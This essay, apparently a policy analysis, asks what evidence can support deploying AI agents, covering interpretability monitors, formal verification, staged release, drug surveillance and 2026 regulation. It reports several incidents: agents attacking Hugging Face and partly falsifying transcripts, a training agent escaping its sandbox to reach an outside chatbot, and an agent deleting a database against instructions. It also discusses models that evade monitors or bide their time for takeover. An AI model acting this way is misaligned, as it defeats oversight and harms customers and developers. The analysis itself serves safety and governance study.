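Interpretability is the study of how models work internally. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was overridingly important to find out what models are thinking. Many researchers then hoped to reverse-engineer a network completely, which could in principle support claims about untested situations. The leading teams have since turned to more immediate problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic on December 3, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

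This is partly because behaviour is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs monitors that work by translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that the effectiveness of many monitoring techniques is poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

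These monitors read activations in episodes that actually happen. They could warn a developer that an agent is about to delete a database, but before release they provide no readings from situations the agent has not yet encountered.

### What a proof would have to describe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what this would require for an AI system. A safety specification defines the acceptable outcomes mathematically. A world model describes how the system's actions lead to outcomes. A verifier then produces a proof, or a reliable bound on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

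Without a world model, developers can prove only that the system's outputs have some property, such as never including a particular command, but customers care about what happens to their data. In the PocketOS incident, one call to a cloud provider deleted both the database and its backups. If a world model had treated the backups as separate, a proof that the agent could never destroy the last copy would have been valid within that model, but its conclusion would have been false for the real service.

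The specification is difficult for a different reason. A rule such as "never delete customer data" would forbid much useful work, and narrowing it to data the customer wants to keep requires a definition of what the customer wants. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for the substitute. Learning the specification from people's choices is also difficult, because most sources of data fit several sets of preferences equally well, however much data there is.

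People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. This could work for a database, where the developers can allow for anything a customer might type. It would help less with a chatbot that gives advice, because no answer could be proved safe if the list includes somebody who takes every answer as encouragement to do something dangerous.

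The broadest objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $u$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-u)^n$. For a coding agent that takes 40 steps, keeping the risk from modelling errors below 0.1% would require a $u$ of at most about 1 in 40,000. By the rule of three, observing 120,000 steps without a modelling error would support that bound. That is 3,000 episodes, as many as the developers needed to test the agent directly, and the steps would again have to come from conditions like those of real use.

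So if developers can check a world model only by sampling, the proof saves them little work. It saves more when they can check parts of the model separately. For example, a model of how a database responds to commands does not depend on which agent sends them, so developers can test it with harmless programs and reuse it for the next agent.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system could have such knowledge in its weights without anyone being able to extract it. They make a stronger case that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. For example, a critic can much more easily challenge the claim that deleting a database leaves its backups intact than the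 claim that good behaviour in tests will continue.

### Proofs have become much cheaper

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of specialist work, and hoped that AI would do most of it. AI has begun to do this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years.

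The proofs are 180 million lines long according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Nobody could read that many lines, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code written by people are enough to check a formal proof of any length.

On October 30, 2026, the security company Zellic published what it believes is the first machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of a Linux program compiled for x86 processors. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the proof does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs, because it works directly on machine code. It still depends on a mathematical model of the x86 instruction set. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical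 properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and the model becomes the difficult part. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet show that the code is correct. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a related point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. When a proof is part of the evidence, reviewers have to check that the verified model matches the system as built.

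Proofs that are easier to produce should therefore help most with the ordinary software around an AI model. Developers might prove that a gateway rejects every command to delete data unless the customer has approved it, whatever the agent does. The required behaviour takes a few lines to state, and the proof does not involve the neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from self-driving cars, where engineers can define safety for the whole vehicle even though they cannot define correct recognition of every object. None of the 2026 results shows how to state in a few lines what a general-purpose agent should do with a customer's data.

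### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle. They usually rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a program designed to contradict its verifier. Suppose a verifier can read any program and correctly report whether it is safe. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, does something unsafe if the verifier reports "safe", and behaves safely if the verifier reports "unsafe". The verifier is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

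But a developer does not need to judge every possible program. Melo and colleagues point out that people can combine components they have proved safe, in ways that preserve safety, to build an unlimited number of provably safe systems. A developer who releases only systems proved safe will reject some safe ones, so undecidability makes this approach less useful but not dangerous.

Neural networks also fall outside the theorem in one respect, because a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed input size always finishes. In principle, developers could try all $2^L$ inputs of $L$ bits and check each output, but even an input of 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of text, has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible values, far too many to test. Melo and colleagues suggest having a second program check each output as the model produces it and replace any that fails with a harmless one. The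 combined system is then guaranteed to pass the check, but somebody still has to write a checking program that can recognise a harmful deletion.

An agent runs its model in a loop that may never end, so the theorem can apply again. Limiting the number of steps removes this difficulty but leaves far too many possible histories to check one by one.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this is not enough for a system that rewrites itself. The paper proves that no algorithm can always determine, from a system's certified safety today, whether the system will still be safe after its next change. It also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would be just as hard to verify. Gumbau Mezquita accepts, however, that one fixed, finite system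 can be verified at one moment.

Like Rice's theorem, the result about self-modification applies only to methods that must work for every system. Developers could still build an agent that adopts a change only if it comes with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita counts this among several forms of containment and argues that each gives up generality, speed or an exact guarantee. That may be a serious loss for a very capable AI, but a proof is still possible for a system whose developers accept it. For the coding agent, whose weights stay fixed between releases, the practical obstacles are the size of the network and the lack of a specification.

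### Should anyone have to open the box?

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that evidence about a model's internal workings is useful, but argues that it should not decide whether people may use the model. The paper considers such evidence unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. It compares models to surgeons, whom hospitals authorise based on training, supervised practice and results, without a theory of how their brains work.

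They also cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model more often than the model's output reflected it, by 53 percentage points. A model can evidently represent a danger and still give the wrong answer, so finding the right knowledge inside it does not show that it will act well. But the gap is also a reason to monitor the activations, since doing so might have caught hazards that the output missed.

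The surgeon comparison works less well for new kinds of AI. Hospitals have a well-supported bridge assumption because they have long experience of how trained people behave when they move from supervised practice to independent work. No such record exists for a new model. Konrad and colleagues rely heavily on monitoring after release, yet they cite a review in which only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a forward-looking study for such monitoring. Monitoring also comes too late if the first serious failure is irreversible, which makes internal evidence more valuable in those cases.

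Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, uses the July attack on Hugging Face to argue for looking inside models. The outside investigators had only the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, some partly falsified. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in the investigators' 91-page report.

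It is unclear whether internal evidence would have changed the outcome. Henry quotes OpenAI as saying that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. He acknowledges that most interpretability techniques work poorly on long tasks by large models.

Konrad and colleagues are right that a full explanation would be a poor condition for release, because nobody can provide one for a large model. A much smaller requirement, which developers could meet now, is to preserve the model and give qualified investigators access to its weights and activations. Investigators could then check a transcript against the computation that produced it.

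## Can limits on use and gradual release fill the gap?

Preserving a model helps investigators after something goes wrong. Developers can also limit in advance where a system is used and by how many people, so that the deployment fits the evidence they have.

### Using a system only where it has passed tests

Companies that run driverless taxis specify the streets, speeds and weather in which their cars may drive. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Waymo's record is good evidence about a service that stays on the kinds of street its cars have already driven. If the weather turns bad, a car can pull over or the company can suspend the service.

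For the coding agent, the equivalent is to withhold access to live databases until the developers have tested that use. The share of use that the tests could not cover then falls from 5% to zero, and the upper end of the deployment risk falls from 5.1% to about 0.1%. Unlike trimming in statistics, this removes the uncovered cases from the deployment as well as from the claim. But customers have to do the database work themselves, and it may be the work they most wanted help with.

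The restriction also has to hold. An instruction is a weak barrier, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's data had been told not to run destructive commands. An account without permission to change live records is a much stronger barrier. If the agent got around this restriction in one in 100 tasks that would otherwise involve a live database, the uncovered share would be 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, with an upper end of about 0.15%.

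By the rule of three, 300 unsuccessful attempts to get through the barrier would support that figure. Testers can make these attempts safely by putting dummy data behind the barrier. But they have to be as resourceful as the agent, and OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Such a domain is harder to define for a general-purpose model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that certification works for aircraft and medical devices partly because physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. Nobody can list everything people might ask a chatbot. But developers can list an agent's tools and permissions, so restrictions are more useful against harmful actions than against harmful advice.

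### Releasing a system gradually

If the developers permanently barred the agent from live databases, they would never learn how it behaves with them. They can instead let a few customers use it on live databases, watch closely, and expand access if nothing goes wrong. This lets them collect data on the new situation while few customers are exposed to it.

Suppose the agent carries out $k$ database episodes a day and fails in a share $r$ of them. The developers withdraw access $D$ days after the first failure, and each failure costs $h$. Then

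$$\text{expected loss} \le h\,(1 + rkD).$$

The 1 is the first failure, and $rkD$ is the expected number of further failures before the developers withdraw access. Because $r$ cannot exceed 1, this limits the loss even from an agent that fails every time. With 10 episodes a day and a two-day delay, there would be at most 21 failures.

The table shows a hypothetical three-month release with the same delay. Each starting rate is the 95% upper bound from the clean record so far.

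| Month | Database episodes a day | Highest plausible failure rate at the start | Expected failures before withdrawal, at most | Upper bound after a clean month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 21 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.01% |

If the developers had started at 1,000 episodes a day, an agent that always failed would have caused 2,001 failures. At $5,000 each, those failures would have cost about $10 million, compared with $105,000 for the same agent in the first month of the gradual release.

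The calculation assumes the early customers resemble the later ones, but volunteers may be unusually careful or have better backups. The developers would do better to choose at random from everyone who wants access, so that every kind of later customer has some chance of appearing in the early data.

It also depends heavily on the delay. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in its isolated environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site, reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This doesn't include the time people need to decide to give the order, which may be the longer part of the delay.

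Some failures stay hidden much longer. If the agent corrupted backups that customers opened only after six months, the table would show no failures in any of its three months. The agent would be working at full scale before anybody discovered the first failure.

### When small exposure is not enough

Gradual release limits how many failures follow the first, but it does not prevent the first. The harm from one failure, $h$, is modest if the system deletes a customer's files. But if one failure is an irreversible catastrophe, $h$ alone is unacceptable, and reducing $k$ or $D$ cannot bring the bound below $h$.

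Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 3,000 episodes. If the rate is in fact 0.1%, a release of that size has a 95% chance of causing the catastrophe it was supposed to guard against. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an extreme case of this problem in their argument about the first AI able to take over.

Developers can sometimes make a failure reversible, for example by delaying every deletion by a week or keeping backups that the agent has no permission to change or delete. This reduces $h$ directly, and developers can check that it works without knowing the agent's intentions.

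A system may also behave differently at larger scale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a large group, and a trial with ten agents might never have produced that behaviour. Popular products attract attackers who would not bother with a small trial. And a model waiting for an unmistakable opportunity would have no reason to act during a trial that gave it little power.

In all these cases, the larger release includes situations that the smaller one could not produce, so the early record does not bound the later risk. Many failures may also happen at once. If a cloud provider changes how one command works, every copy of the agent may start failing on the same day. At 1,000 episodes a day, a two-day delay could allow 2,000 failures, even after three months without one.

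The release schedule also has to finish before the agent changes. The schedule in the table takes about three months, which is roughly the time between the releases of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the developers replace the model that often, they will either spend most of their time in the early stages of release or have to assume that the new model resembles the old one.

### What happens to drugs after approval

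For decades, drug regulators have combined staged trials with later surveillance. A new drug usually goes to a few dozen people first, then to a few hundred, and then into larger trials. After approval, doctors and manufacturers report suspected harms.

Drug trials can miss many reactions that are left for surveillance to find after approval. Most of the pivotal trials, on which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its approvals, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). If none of 1,000 patients has a particular reaction, up to 0.3% of later patients, or 3,000 in every million, could still have it. Reactions that take years to develop would not appear in a six-month trial of any size.

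Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 59 safety communications and 61 boxed warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind of warning. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

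The trials missed something worth a public warning for about a third of the drugs, but the FDA very rarely concluded that a drug should leave the market. For most of the affected drugs, surveillance changed how doctors used them. Ross, a co-author of the study, told MDedge that the safety communications showed the FDA was doing a good job of following new drugs. This is a fair reading, because the number of safety events recorded depends on how hard regulators look as well as on how much the trials missed.

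Downing and colleagues also found that events were 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on earlier evidence of benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) counts a wider range of events, including additions to the ordinary warnings on a drug's label. It found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 had later safety actions, after a median of 2.2 years. Ordinary warnings were added for 33 of the drugs. At most 12 of the 52 (23%) had the kinds of event that Downing and colleagues counted.

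Drugs are easier to monitor than AI systems in several ways, which weakens the case for releasing AI gradually by analogy with drugs. A tablet taken in the tenth year is chemically the same as one taken in the trial. It cannot detect that it is in a trial, and its effect on one patient usually doesn't depend on how many other people take it. The harm from a drug also usually builds up patient by patient, so surveillance can still be useful if it takes years to find a problem.

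### Models that are dangerous before release

Most of a drug's risk falls on the people who take it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is why testing before release suits drugs, cars and toys better than powerful AI. A model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Somebody could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test just before public release is too late for any of these.

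METR recommends that companies forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also recommends tighter security, monitoring of internal use, and more openness about unreleased models.

The attack on Hugging Face strongly supports METR's view. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A rule that applied only to released models would not have required OpenAI to test it.

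OpenAI has since changed its approach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think it can yet rely on the model's own good behaviour. In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, their Slack messages and the company's source code. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk.

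This is a gradual release that starts inside the company, but the early stages are not always small. OpenAI says research can involve larger arrangements than public use does, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. In the formula for expected loss, $k$ may therefore be larger before release than after, at least for some kinds of work.

Monitoring of internal use has improved, but it is hard to say by how much. In July 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. Because the company already knew about the misbehaviour in these tasks, the replay cannot measure how often the monitoring misses misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

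Company rules do not treat internal use consistently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company planned to release it. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which describes how the company complies with European and Californian law, mainly covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting around human oversight.

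### What counts as evidence in 2026

The European Union has the most detailed legal requirements for testing. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial tests. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The article doesn't specify a failure rate that the tests must establish.

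These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrections, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (Gao, 2026). It can also restrict market access and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

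The power to evaluate models could matter more than the fines, because the office does not have to rely on tests the provider chose. But the office still has to know what to examine. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

American law relies more on disclosure. California's SB-53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Seth and Sankarapu note that the law omits outside safety assessments, which were part of an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires published safety plans and incident reports. Access for government testers began as a voluntary arrangement in 2024, when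 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since replaced by CAISI, test major new models before release. Such an agreement gives the government evidence but sets no standard for what the evidence must show.

Companies' own policies include more than one round of tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations during training and before and after deployment, along with commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before safeguards are ready.

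In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), OpenAI proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which presents the evidence as an explicit argument. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A safety case would at least have to include its bridge assumptions, which a list of test scores can leave out.

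### Claims that tests cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments are relying on tests to support claims that tests cannot verify. They examined 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access that each one's evidence seems to require with the access independent evaluators can usually get. They call the difference the audit gap.

All seven main cases they discuss had a gap. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing programme, came closest to having none because many of its claims are narrow enough to check from behaviour. They judged that evaluators could partly meet the EU's requirements with better access to models. They thought the access needed for SB-53 was not available at any useful scale.

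The gap that testing leaves depends on the kind of claim. Tests can show that a model has some ability, or measure its bias on a defined set of tasks, but by the two-model argument they cannot show that it has no hidden objective.

Seth and Sankarapu's point about tests is stronger than their point about laws. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must take measures against risks that include the loss of human control. A company can take measures against a risk without proving that the risk is absent. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that a company may satisfy the law even if nobody can verify the underlying claim, and that their ratings are partly a matter of judgement. They also checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal texts. Still, the gap is real if a regulator or customer reads a completed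 evaluation as proof of safety, whatever the law requires.

They want governments to keep using tests, but propose that laws state what tests can establish and set different standards for claims about hidden properties. They also want independent evaluators to try adding evidence from inside the model, though this evidence has the usual limits. If it proves unreliable, they think governments should ask companies for narrower claims.

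METR criticises the emphasis on testing before release, but says in a footnote to the same essay that such testing is probably necessary for responsible development. A required test will catch faults that a hurried company would otherwise release, and it gives monitors a baseline for noticing changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to attack forbidden targets was a good reason for concern, whatever the model believed about the test. Regulators can therefore block a release after a failed test, and allow only a small release with close monitoring after a passed one.

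A rule like this gives companies an incentive to choose tests that their models will pass, so it matters who runs them. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme has rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI set up this pilot itself, whereas the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model without an invitation from the developer.
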